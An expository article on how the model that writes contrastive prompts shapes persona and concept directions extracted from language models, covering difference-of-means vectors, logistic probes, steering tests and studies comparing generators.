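# How the model that writes contrastive prompts shapes the concept directions extracted

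## How does a written description of a trait become a direction inside a model?

A concept direction is a list of numbers that researchers take to represent a concept, such as honesty or malice, inside a large language model. They can measure the model's internal state along the direction to estimate how strongly the concept is present, or push the state along it to change how the model behaves. AI safety researchers use such directions to detect when a chatbot is becoming sycophantic, for example, or to reduce that tendency.

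To find a direction, researchers compare the model's internal activations on examples that show the concept with its activations on examples that lack or oppose it. People used to write these examples by hand, but in much recent work a second language model writes them from a short description of the trait. The second model's habits of phrasing, or how it interprets a word like "evil", could influence the direction.

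Extracting a direction usually involves three models. The generator turns the trait description into contrasting prompts, questions or texts. Researchers look for the direction inside the target model. The judge scores how strongly a response shows the trait, usually from 0 to 100. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), a study of an interface for people who design their own chatbots, used Claude Haiku 3.5 as generator, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as target and GPT-4.1-mini as judge. The judge came from a different company to guard against biases that might arise if Haiku also did the grading. Researchers need access to the target's internals, which in practice means its weights must be public, while the generator and judge need only produce text.

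### Activations, directions and probes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the rest in place. In the notation of Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, leaving out a normalisation step, one layer does this:

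h′ = h + attention(h)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the vector that arrives at the layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given token and layer is an activation.

Most of the work on concept directions assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight line through this space, so that more of the concept means further along the line. For something as broad as a persona the assumption is probably wrong in detail, as Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, concede about their own results. It does make extraction very cheap. The usual method, difference of means, needs only two averages:

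v = mean of h over positive examples − mean of h over negative examples

Suppose activations had just two coordinates, and the positive examples averaged (4, 1) while the negative ones averaged (1, 1). The difference is (3, 0), where the second coordinate cancels because it is the same in both averages. Contrastive pairs are appealing because topic, grammar and language cancel in the same way if both poles share them, though any other difference between the poles remains, whether or not it is part of the trait.

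A logistic probe reaches a direction by fitting instead of averaging. It gives each activation a probability of being positive,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

where w·h is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Training adjusts w to make the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] as small as possible, with y equal to 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. Nothing in that expression favours the intended feature over some other feature that separates the two sets equally well.

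With a direction in hand, reading means taking the dot product of an activation with v. Steering means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model generates text:

h ← h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength, but the effect of a given α depends on how large the activations are at that layer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescales v to the average length of the activations there, so that α is a fraction of that length.

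These methods are crude, but they work reasonably well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in their benchmark, *AXBENCH*, and found that difference of means was among the best at detection. For steering, prompting the model beat every method that worked on activations.

Cosine similarity compares the angles of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, extracted vectors for ten personality traits and found a cosine similarity of 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable". They attribute this to cultural stereotypes in the target model's training text, which may be right. But one generator wrote the prompts for both traits.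 If it described calm people and dependable people in similar terms, that would also make the vectors more similar, and cosine similarity alone cannot distinguish this effect from stereotypes in the training text.

The other number is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Three positive and three negative texts make nine positive-negative pairs. If a probe gives the positive text the higher score in eight of them, its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. Probes score tokens, but the labels apply to whole texts, so Wu and colleagues use the highest token score in each text as that text's score. AUROC measures performance on a particular set of test examples, so it matters who wrote them.

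### The persona-vector pipeline

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known automated method. Its pipeline takes little more than the name and description of a character trait and produces a persona vector, which is a steering vector for that trait. Later papers have reused the pipeline with small changes, often with "evil" among the traits.

The process starts with a description of the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, define evil as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people, or to make them suffer, out of malice. The generator receives the trait, its description and a long template, and Lu and colleagues print their version of the template in full. The template requires a single reply containing five pairs of instructions, forty questions, and a scoring prompt for the judge.

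In each pair of instructions, the positive one tells the target model to show the trait, and the negative one tells it to avoid the trait and show the opposing behaviour. The generator therefore has to choose an opposing behaviour. For evil, it could be kindness, indifference or ordinary helpfulness. In the pair that Moskvoretskii and colleagues publish, the negative side is a natural helper devoted to human wellbeing. A vector built from such pairs runs from benevolence to malice, rather than from ordinary assistant behaviour to malice. Izawa and colleagues call their negative prompts "neutral", which is slightly misleading because the prompts are meant to suppress the trait.

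The positive side of the same pair describes a man named Alex, who treats every action as a move on a chessboard, speaks with quiet malice and enjoys the pain he causes. Neither the chessboard nor the quiet voice is in the definition. The prompt describes a calculating kind of evil, while the definition would also fit a bully with no plan. The prompt describes a character because the study used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore rewrote the usual system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, as character descriptions.

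The template asks for five distinct pairs of instructions that capture different aspects of the trait, and the generator chooses the aspects. It also gives one example pair, for the trait "impolite", whose positive instruction opens with "Your responses should be". Feng and colleagues, who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the generator, print a pair for the trait "consistent" in which both instructions open with "Your responses should". Their template probably contained the same example pair, in which case the generator was following the example's pattern.

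The next step is to write forty questions that should let the model express the trait without naming it. For evil, one question asks what to do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside. Half of the questions are used for extraction and the other half for testing. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' version, the wallet question is used for extraction, and one of the test questions has Alex advising someone who wants to get ahead quickly at work. Each question determines which forms of the trait can appear in the answers. For example, answers to the wallet question can easily involve theft but have little room for cruelty.

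The template instructs the generator to describe the trait in the scoring prompt "in your own words" and to keep its understanding consistent with the instructions and questions it has just written. The judge follows that prompt, so it works from the generator's paraphrase of the definition. If the generator interpreted evil as cold calculation, the rubric is likely to assign high scores to cold calculation.

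The target model then answers every extraction question under every instruction. Five pairs of instructions and twenty questions give 200 responses, 100 on each side. Karny and colleagues used all forty questions and got 400. Asked about the wallet under an evil instruction, the model might advise keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet. Under the opposite instruction, it would presumably advise returning everything. The target model writes these responses itself, but it follows instructions that the generator wrote.

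The judge then scores the responses, and researchers discard those that didn't follow their instruction. The criteria vary. Karny and colleagues kept a positive response if it scored above 50 for the trait and a negative one if it scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026), which applies persona vectors to the writing and grading of short answers, also sets a minimum of 50 for coherence. Filtering also changes the makeup of the sample, since some instructions lose more responses than others.

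The choice of judge seems to matter little at this step. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and repeated the extraction for four traits, each trait's old and new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93. Both extractions used responses to the same instructions and questions, so the experiment did not test whether the choice of generator matters.

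For each remaining response, the researcher averages the activations over all of its tokens, which gives one vector per layer. The researcher then averages these vectors separately for the positive and negative responses and subtracts the negative average from the positive one. This gives a candidate persona vector at every layer of the model.

Researchers must also choose a layer. *Persona Matters* uses the same one, about halfway up the model, for all traits. Feng and colleagues compared five layers by steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at each with a coefficient of 1 and having the judge score the results on the held-out questions. The average trait score was 50.5 at layer 5, 56.9 at layer 15, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25, and layer 20 was best for eight of the ten traits. This procedure is sensible, but the generator wrote both the held-out questions and the rubric, so its interpretation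 of the trait also affects which layer is chosen.

The same kind of test is the main check that a vector works. For "outgoing", Feng and colleagues report an average score of 45.4 without steering, 85.0 with a coefficient of 1 and 97.7 with a coefficient of 2. The score for "self-interested" rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 at the highest coefficient, which they attribute to the target model's safety training.

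### Three designs

The three designs in use differ in what the generator writes. In the persona-vector pipeline, the generator writes instructions and questions, and the activations come from text the target model produced.

Researchers can make more of the decisions themselves within this design. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to remove personas from a model's weights. They begin with a "persona card" for each trait, which defines the opposite pole (for evil, a humane and prosocial persona) and lists what does not count as the trait, such as verbosity, directness or merely discussing objectionable conduct. Their generator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then writes 200 questions, five pairs of instructions for building the dataset and five differently worded pairs for testing. The cards limit the generator's choices about what each trait means, but the construction and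 test sets both still use its phrasing.

In the second design, the generator writes the whole text or conversation, and the researcher records the target model's activations as it reads. Most probes for monitoring deployed models come from this kind of data. AxBench is the clearest large example, though its negative examples are unusual.

The input is a list of concept descriptions, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with 500 for each set of experiments. GPT-4o-mini first classifies each concept as belonging to ordinary text, code or mathematics. To make positive examples, the researchers draw random instructions of that genre from an existing pool, and GPT-4o-mini answers them in a way that includes the concept. To make negative examples, they draw instructions from all three genres (70% text, 15% code, 15% mathematics) and have the target model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, answer them normally.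 A training set has 72 positive and 72 negative examples, and each example costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

In this training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote every positive response and Gemma wrote every negative one, so the label also identifies the author. All the concepts share the same negative examples, so any consistent difference between the two models' prose enters every difference-of-means vector in the same way. Wu and colleagues add harder negatives only to the test set. To make these, GPT-4o-mini lists phrases related to the concept, keeps those with more than one meaning, and writes texts that use the wrong meaning. For a concept about river banks, it might write about lenders.

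The same model can also write both sides of each pair. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) needed steering vectors to test a tool that describes activations in words, so they had Claude Opus 4.8 write 64 pairs of passages for each of 58 concepts. They dropped one concept, xylophones, because its vector did not make the target model talk about xylophones. Using one writer removes the difference between two models' styles, but that writer can still write differently when a passage has to contain the concept.

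Some studies fall between the first design and the second. In one variant of the evil experiment, Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed the target model sample dialogues that they had drafted with GPT-5.1 and edited by hand, then had it continue a new dialogue. The activations come from the target model's own words, but those words follow examples that another model helped to write.

The third design puts each of two contrasting instructions before the same stock responses. The target model reads "you are a malicious person" followed by a stock answer about the wallet, then "you are a kind person" followed by the same answer, and the researcher subtracts the activations over the answer. Because the answer is identical in both cases, any difference in activations must come from the instruction, through attention. The resulting direction therefore can't reflect differences in length or vocabulary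 between evil and kind answers, but it can still reflect the wording of the instructions. The stock answers also determine the situations in which the researcher measures the contrast.

| Who settles it | Instructions only | Whole text | Instructions before fixed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the trait and its opposite | Generator, within the description | Generator, within the description; in AxBench the negative side is ordinary text | Generator, if it writes the instructions |
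| Topics and situations | Generator, or a common list of questions | Generator, or a pool of existing instructions | Whoever supplies the responses |
| Words at the tokens where activations are read | Target model, under the generator's instructions | Generator on the positive side; generator or target model on the negative side | Same words on both sides |
| Which examples to keep | Judge, with the generator's rubric | Often no one: the label follows from the request | Often no one: the label follows from the instruction |

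### From two words to 240 traits

The first steering vectors needed hardly any writing. In 2023, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for prompts as short as "Love" and "Hate" and used the result to control sentiment. Panickssery and colleagues moved to datasets of many contrasting prompts for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. By early 2025, AxBench had a model writing training texts for hundreds of concepts, and later that year Chen and colleagues' pipeline had a model write instructions, questions and rubrics. Hand-written pairs surely reflected the habits of whoever wrote them, but when one model writes all the texts, its habits can affect hundreds of directions at once.

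Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for 240 traits, including "speculative", "dramatic" and "acerbic", to map the range of characters a chatbot can play. They developed the list of traits and the short descriptions iteratively with Claude Sonnet 4, so they used a model even for the step that the pipeline leaves to people. A frontier model then wrote five pairs of instructions per trait, or 1,200 pairs in all. Three target models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 240 questions under every instruction, producing 2,400 responses per trait per model. Researchers could not plausibly write that many prompts by hand for each new study, or read all the responses.

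Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest spread in a set of vectors, to the trait vectors. Four components accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma and in Qwen, and seven did in Llama. In all three models the first component ran from traits like conscientious and calm to traits like flippant and mercurial, and the traits' positions along it correlated at more than 0.81 between any two models. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that resemblance to the default assistant is a salient property inside these models. They also found a similar axis when they started from roles instead of traits, which supports their reading. But all three models were given the same prompts. If the generator tends to write impulsive characters in one register and conscientious ones in another, the results would agree partly because of that shared wording,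 and a single set of prompts cannot show how much of the agreement it explains.

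## Why would the habits of the model that writes the examples end up in the direction?

Difference of means keeps every difference between the two sets of examples. If the generator gives evil characters short sentences and kind characters long ones, sentence length becomes part of the evil vector.

### What the subtraction keeps

Suppose that an activation is roughly a sum of features, and that each feature adds its own vector whenever it is present. Suppose also that every positive example shows the trait and no negative example does. Write c for the trait's vector, n₁, n₂ and so on for the vectors of the nuisance features, and b for the average of everything else. If nuisance feature j occurs in a share pⱼ⁺ of the positive examples and a share pⱼ⁻ of the negative ones, the two averages are

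mean over positives = b + c + Σ pⱼ⁺ nⱼ

mean over negatives = b + Σ pⱼ⁻ nⱼ

and their difference is

v = c + Σ (pⱼ⁺ − pⱼ⁻) nⱼ

Each nuisance feature therefore enters the direction in proportion to how much more often it occurs at one pole than at the other. A habit that appears in 90% of the texts at both poles drops out, while one that appears in 30% of the positives and 10% of the negatives gets a weight of 0.2, even though most of the texts lack it.

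Many of a generator's choices can cancel out if both poles share them. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose 100 subjects for each concept, and the researchers put every subject into both poles, as in "an engineer is young" and "an engineer is old". Gemini's choice of occupations can't bias that age vector, at least if the target model represents "old" in the same way for engineers as for merchants. Prompts written more freely rarely match this closely. In *AutoLexSteer* (2026), Wang, Cowley and colleagues point out that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, answer format and framing. They had GPT-4o write paired lists of clue words and dropped any pair whose lists differed in length by more than two tokens, because a probe could otherwise use length instead of meaning.

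Writing more pairs reduces only the imbalances that arise by chance. If the generator uses a nuisance feature with probability one half at both poles, the share of examples containing it will typically differ between the poles by about 0.07 with 100 independent examples per pole, and by about 0.007 with 10,000. But if the generator uses the feature in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, the difference is about 0.6 at both sample sizes.

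Examples from one generator are also not independent. If each example has a correlation of 0.1 with every other in some feature, no number of examples can estimate that feature's average more precisely than ten independent ones would. The persona-vector pipeline has this problem because all of its responses depend on five pairs of instructions. If one of the five positive instructions for evil describes a chess player, about a fifth of the positive responses are written as a chess player, however many questions the generator writes.

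### An illustration with two generators

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Let c and n have length 1 and stand at right angles, and let n be a theatrical tone that one generator uses in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. Then

v₁ = c + 0.6n

cosine of v₁ with c = 1 / √(1 + 0.36) ≈ 0.86

A second generator uses the same tone at both poles, but it sets 80% of its positives and 20% of its negatives in an office. The office feature, m, also has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The second generator's vector is v₂ = c + 0.6m, and its cosine with the trait is also 0.86. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is 1/1.36, or about 0.74. Their average is c + 0.3n + 0.3m, and its cosine with the trait is 0.92, so averaging removes part of the error.

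That improvement depends on the two generators having different biases:

| Bias of the second generator | Cosine between the two vectors | Cosine of their average with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| A different feature, equally strong | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| The same feature at the same pole | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| The same feature at the opposite pole | 0.47 | 1.00 |

Agreement between two generators' vectors is weak evidence that either vector captures the trait, because the generators may share a bias. If both write evil in the same theatrical way, their vectors will match, and averaging them will leave the theatricality in. Averaging cancels the biases when they are equal and opposite, even though the two vectors then disagree.

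Real features needn't have equal lengths or be at right angles to each other. If n were twice as long as c, the cosine between v₁ and the trait would fall to 0.64. Small imbalances also add up. Ten separate nuisance features, each with an imbalance of only 0.3, would lower the cosine to 0.73.

Researchers disagree about how similar the biases of different models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested models on 100 open-ended queries and found that different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes sharing phrases word for word. A reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), objects that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Even among answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded the original paper's threshold for similarity, though the original paper's own same-prompt pairs did so two to three times as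 often. The objection matters for claims about creativity, but it is less reassuring for extraction pipelines, where all generators receive the same description and template. Similarity that comes from sharing a prompt would still give them a common bias.

### Age, gender and topic

The effect is easy to see in image generation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) uses contrasting prompts written by GPT-4.1-mini to extract directions from a text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns a prompt into vectors. When the prompts for age contrast "a young woman" with "an old man", moving along the resulting direction changes the gender of the person in the picture as well as the age. The formula predicts this, since a feature that is always present at one pole and never at the other gets a weight of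 1, the same as the trait.

Ekin and Gandelsman's corrected version uses "person" at both poles and averages only the vectors for the words "young" and "old". The image edits look cleaner, but the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. It is also only visual, with no score. It shows how a biased set of prompts affects a direction, but doesn't measure how often a generator writes such a set.

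In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in language models by deliberately biasing the training data. They took ten concepts from AxBench, sorted the instructions into five topic groups, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group. They computed the vector by subtracting the average of all the concepts' means from the target concept's mean.

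With the skewed set, this vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so its topic component was about 1.6 times as large as the rest of the vector, well above the 0.6 in the illustration. Its steering score, which combines concept expression, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the balanced set. Deleting the topic component from the skewed vector raised the score to 0.583, so that component seems to account for the whole loss. A 90% skew is heavy, but a generator that kept returning to office scenes for one trait could produce something like it.

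The nuisance feature can even be the answer itself. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradiction items, the models succeeded almost exactly when they answered "contradiction" and failed when they answered "entailment", so a vector built from successes and failures captured a preference for one label, which need not involve any better reasoning. Replacing difference of means with principal component analysis did not help, because it summarised the same flawed contrast, and accuracy on the entailment items still collapsed to 44.2%.

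### Which habits matter?

The habit researchers report most often is a narrow vocabulary. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) found that studies describe AI text as less lexically diverse than human text, with two exceptions. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared two generations of models with news writing and found that the newer, instruction-tuned models varied less in vocabulary and syntax. But in *SlopBench* (2026), every model used a more varied vocabulary than the matching human texts in every domain, and *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) reports lexical diversity about 32% higher in model text. The result evidently depends on which human texts are used for comparison and on their length.

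There is better evidence that models write in a repetitive style. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by models with about 800 by people on the same topics. The two sets were equally varied in content, but the average stylistic distance between two essays was 0.089 for the models and 0.348 for the people. Stock phrases are part of this repetition. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted "one of the most" 2,787 times in a large body of model text and 870 times in the corresponding human text.

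Repetitive phrasing does no direct harm if it is the same at both poles, because it cancels out. It matters when the stock phrases differ between the poles, or when the generator exaggerates the contrast. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EPSVEC*, found signs of exaggeration in film reviews written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A classifier trained on real reviews recognised the sentiment of the generated ones almost perfectly, but did noticeably worse on reviews by people, who often mix praise and complaint. A sentiment direction built from the generated reviews might run from scathing to gushing and fit lukewarm reviews rather badly.

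Every general habit of the generator does become a problem if the generator writes one pole and people write the other. Authorship then matches the label exactly, so the direction contains the whole difference between model text and human text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues deliberately use this difference to make synthetic data more realistic. They take the average for real texts with some attribute, such as abstracts on microbiology, and subtract the average for generated texts with the same attribute. This cancels out microbiology and leaves the gap between real and generated abstracts.

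The writers' habits also end up in the direction in AxBench, where GPT-4o-mini and Gemma wrote the examples for opposite poles, because models are easy to tell apart by their prose. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to identify which chatbot had written a response. For any two of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time. Shuffling the words in each response hardly lowered accuracy, so word choice accounts for much of the difference between models, and it can affect activations throughout a text.

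### When the target model writes the responses

In the persona-vector pipeline, the target model writes the responses at both poles, so its general style cancels out, and the generator's punctuation and favourite phrases mostly disappear. The generator's choices can still affect the activations through the content of the responses and through attention to the instruction.

The content route usually weakens a bias. Suppose that a share t of responses show a nuisance feature when their instruction contains it, and a share s show it when the instruction doesn't. The imbalance in the responses is then

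(t − s) × (p⁺ − p⁻)

where p⁺ and p⁻ now refer to the instructions. With t = 0.6 and s = 0.1, an imbalance of 0.6 in the instructions becomes 0.3 in the responses, and in the earlier illustration the cosine with the trait would rise from 0.86 to 0.96. On the other hand, the target model can add associations of its own. Given an instruction to play a villain who treats life as chess, it might adopt a formal, old-fashioned English that the instruction never mentioned.

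Sun and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how much of a model's habits survives when a second model reworks its text. After another model had paraphrased or translated the responses, their classifiers still identified which model wrote the originals more than 90% of the time. Accuracy stayed well above chance even for summaries. So a model's habits include what it mentions and how much it explains, as well as its choice of words. But paraphrasing is supposed to preserve content, and a target model answering questions in character has much more freedom, so less of the generator's influence probably survives.

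### Fitted probes

A logistic probe can absorb the same biases, but in different proportions, because, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, it uses all the training activations and not only the two averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove how the two are related. With unlimited data, and if activations vary in the same way within each pole, the probe's direction is

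w ∝ Σ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within a pole. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which examples at the same pole vary a lot, and increases the weight of directions in which they hardly vary. A probe therefore favours whatever separates the poles most consistently.

Return to the theatrical generator, and let the strength of the trait vary from text to text. It follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, centred on 1 at the positive pole and 0 at the negative pole. The best logistic probe gives the trait a weight of 1/s². It gives the theatrical tone, which is either present or absent, a weight of

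ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 2.77

If the trait is steady, with s = 0.2, its weight is 25 and the probe's cosine with the trait is 0.99. If it is erratic, with s = 0.8, its weight is 1.56 and the cosine falls to 0.49. With difference of means, the cosine is 0.86 in both cases. A phrase that appears in every positive text and no negative one would be worse, because nothing in the training data would limit its weight.

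Fitting a classifier to put less weight on a nuisance feature does not always give a better direction, either. Marks and Tegmark describe a feature that is perfectly balanced between true and false statements but is not orthogonal to truth. Difference of means still recovers the truth direction, while logistic regression tilts away from it to reduce interference from the feature. They trained both methods on statements about cities, then added each direction to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B as it classified false statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The difference-of-means direction moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those it gives for true statements, and the logistic direction moved them 13%, although the two had similar accuracy as classifiers. In the 70B model, the figures were 58% and 55%, respectively.

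High accuracy can come almost entirely from correlated features. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this for 148 kinds of object in a vision model. For each object, such as a horse, they trained an ordinary probe and collected images without the object that the probe wrongly accepted. They then trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. The second probes were trained without any images of their target objects, yet averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The average cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.62.

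### Why successful steering does not single out a direction

The biased vector v = c + 0.6n would do well on the usual check, in which a judge scores only the trait in steered responses. Adding αv moves the activation by α along c, as adding αc would. It also moves the activation along n, but that shouldn't lower the trait score unless it spoils the response.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a more general argument. Let o(h) be the model's output scores for the next token as a function of the activation h. For a small steering coefficient,

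o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with each coordinate of the activation. If some nonzero vector u has Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv, so v and v + u have the same effect on the outputs. Any multiple of u works as well. Infinitely many vectors in different directions therefore steer the model identically, and no test of its outputs can tell which of them represents the trait.

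The proof assumes that the model is smooth almost everywhere, that prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and that steering has some effect. It also requires the rank of J to be lower than the number of coordinates in h, since otherwise no such u exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effective rank is low in practice, but that only makes Ju close to zero. J also changes with the prompt, so a single u would have to work for every prompt. They estimate the number of such directions from the spread of activations over 200 prompts, and acknowledge that they have not shown this to match the null space of J.

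Their experiments support a looser conclusion. For five traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they added a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector and compared trait scores with and without it. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which is negligible by the usual convention. The outputs did change, however. In Llama, the formality vector shifted the next-token scores by a distance of 119, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length shifted them by a further 64.

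Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared difference of means with principal component analysis. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but produced similar scores. They take this as striking evidence that different directions can be equivalent, but it could also mean that neither vector changed sentiment much at the strength tested.

Steering tests can miss a bias from the generator even when it changes the output, if nobody scores that change. Better data would help more than further steering tests of the same kind. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) considers a case where a method recovers the concepts only up to an unknown linear mixture, so each steering vector may change all of them. Undoing the mixture requires, for every concept, pairs of samples that differ only in that concept. A malicious chess player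 and a kindly helper with no interest in chess don't meet this requirement, because they differ in both malice and interest in chess.

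## Does it matter which model writes the examples?

Few studies have changed the generator while keeping the target model fixed, but four from 2026 come close enough to be informative. They measured different things, and the generator made little difference to some results and a large difference to others.

### Steering scores

Feng and colleagues used system prompts written by three smaller generators to extract their ten personality vectors again for LLaMA-3-8B. They tested the vectors on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions for each of the Big Five, the personality dimensions commonly used in psychology. Each dimension's score is the sum of the scores for its two opposite poles, such as outgoing and solitary, and the maximum appears to be 10.

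| Generator | Average PersonalityBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B | 8.93 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend on a frontier generator. They point out that even with the smallest Qwen model as the generator, it beat a prompt containing a single adjective (8.39) and an earlier steering method called ActAdd (8.20). But two other baselines in their main results both scored 9.43, one that adjusts individual neurons linked to personality and one that prompts the target with model-written trait descriptions. Persona vectors came first among the methods that need no training when Claude was the generator, but would have come third with any of the Qwen models.

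The size of these differences is hard to judge because the scores are close to the top of the scale. Fine-tuning the target for each trait gave 9.61, so Claude's vectors had almost no room to do better. If the maximum is 10, the smallest generator scored 1.07 below it and Claude 0.40 below. Feng and colleagues report one average per generator, without scores for individual traits or repeated runs, so a generator could have failed badly on one trait without much effect on its average.

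The experiment mainly tests capability, because three of the generators belong to one family and the fourth is much stronger than any of them. Comparing Claude with an equally capable model from another company would be a better test of how a generator's habits affect the results. The experiment also seems to have changed only the system prompts. If the questions and the judge's rubric still came from Claude, the scores don't capture all of the generator's influence.

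### How similar are the directions?

You can't tell from steering scores whether two generators led to the same direction, because different vectors can steer equally well. *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth, 2026) does report cosine similarities, but its generator was more constrained than the one in the persona-vector pipeline.

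Fichtel and colleagues wanted to tailor explanations to groups such as game developers and philosophers. A model read 500 answers from each of eleven Stack Exchange forums and described the writers' style and knowledge in short sentences. The researchers then picked the five style attributes and five knowledge attributes most strongly associated with each group. They turned each attribute into a positive prompt, such as "You include code snippets", and used a template to write the negative one, "You do NOT include code snippets". They took the difference between the activations for the two prompts, then computed a weighted average of the differences over the ten attributes.

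Qwen2.5-7B extracted the original attributes. Fichtel and colleagues repeated the extraction with Llama and Ministral models of about 8 billion parameters, and compared the new vectors with the original ones in three targets. These are averages over the eleven groups and the three layers they steered:

| Target model | Cosine of Llama-based with Qwen-based vectors | Cosine of Ministral-based with Qwen-based vectors |
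|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Llama 8B | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Fichtel and colleagues take these values as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of model. They did not repeat the steering, which would have needed much more computation. At the lowest cosine in the table, 0.81, the new vector's component perpendicular to the original is still 0.72 times as long as its parallel component.

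The template may account for much of the similarity. Every attribute vector contains the difference between a plain statement and one with "do NOT" in it, whatever the attribute is. Suppose that this common part has length 1, that each attribute adds a part of its own with length 1, and that all of these parts are at right angles. Averaging ten attributes with equal weights leaves the common part at 1 and shrinks the rest to 1/√10. Two vectors with no attributes in common would then have a cosine of

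1 / (1 + 1/10) ≈ 0.91

On these assumptions, the vector for game developers would be about as close to the vector for philosophers as the vectors in the table are to each other. The ablation compares only vectors for the same group, so it can't rule this out.

Other changes to the data can move a direction further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from descriptions, dialogues and narration, and in the open model Apertus-8B the vectors from different formats had cosines below 0.5. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors extracted for one type of cue from different sets of questions. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors from two of the sets and from the pooled data had cosines between 0.72 and 0.91, while a vector from a third set, taken at a very early layer, matched none of them. Cosines of 0.81 to 0.96 are high compared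 with these, but neither comparison involves a template that puts the same difference into every vector.

### The same emotions in two models' stories

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, crossed two generators with two targets. Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion, and each model then read both sets. For every emotion, the researchers averaged the target's activations over the stories. They then removed the main directions of variation among 40 neutral stories, which came from the same generator.

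They applied principal component analysis to the 171 vectors and compared the first two components with human ratings of the emotion words. They correlated the first component with valence, which is how pleasant an emotion is, and the second with arousal, which is how activated or agitated a person feels. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer:

| Target model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
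|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.20 |
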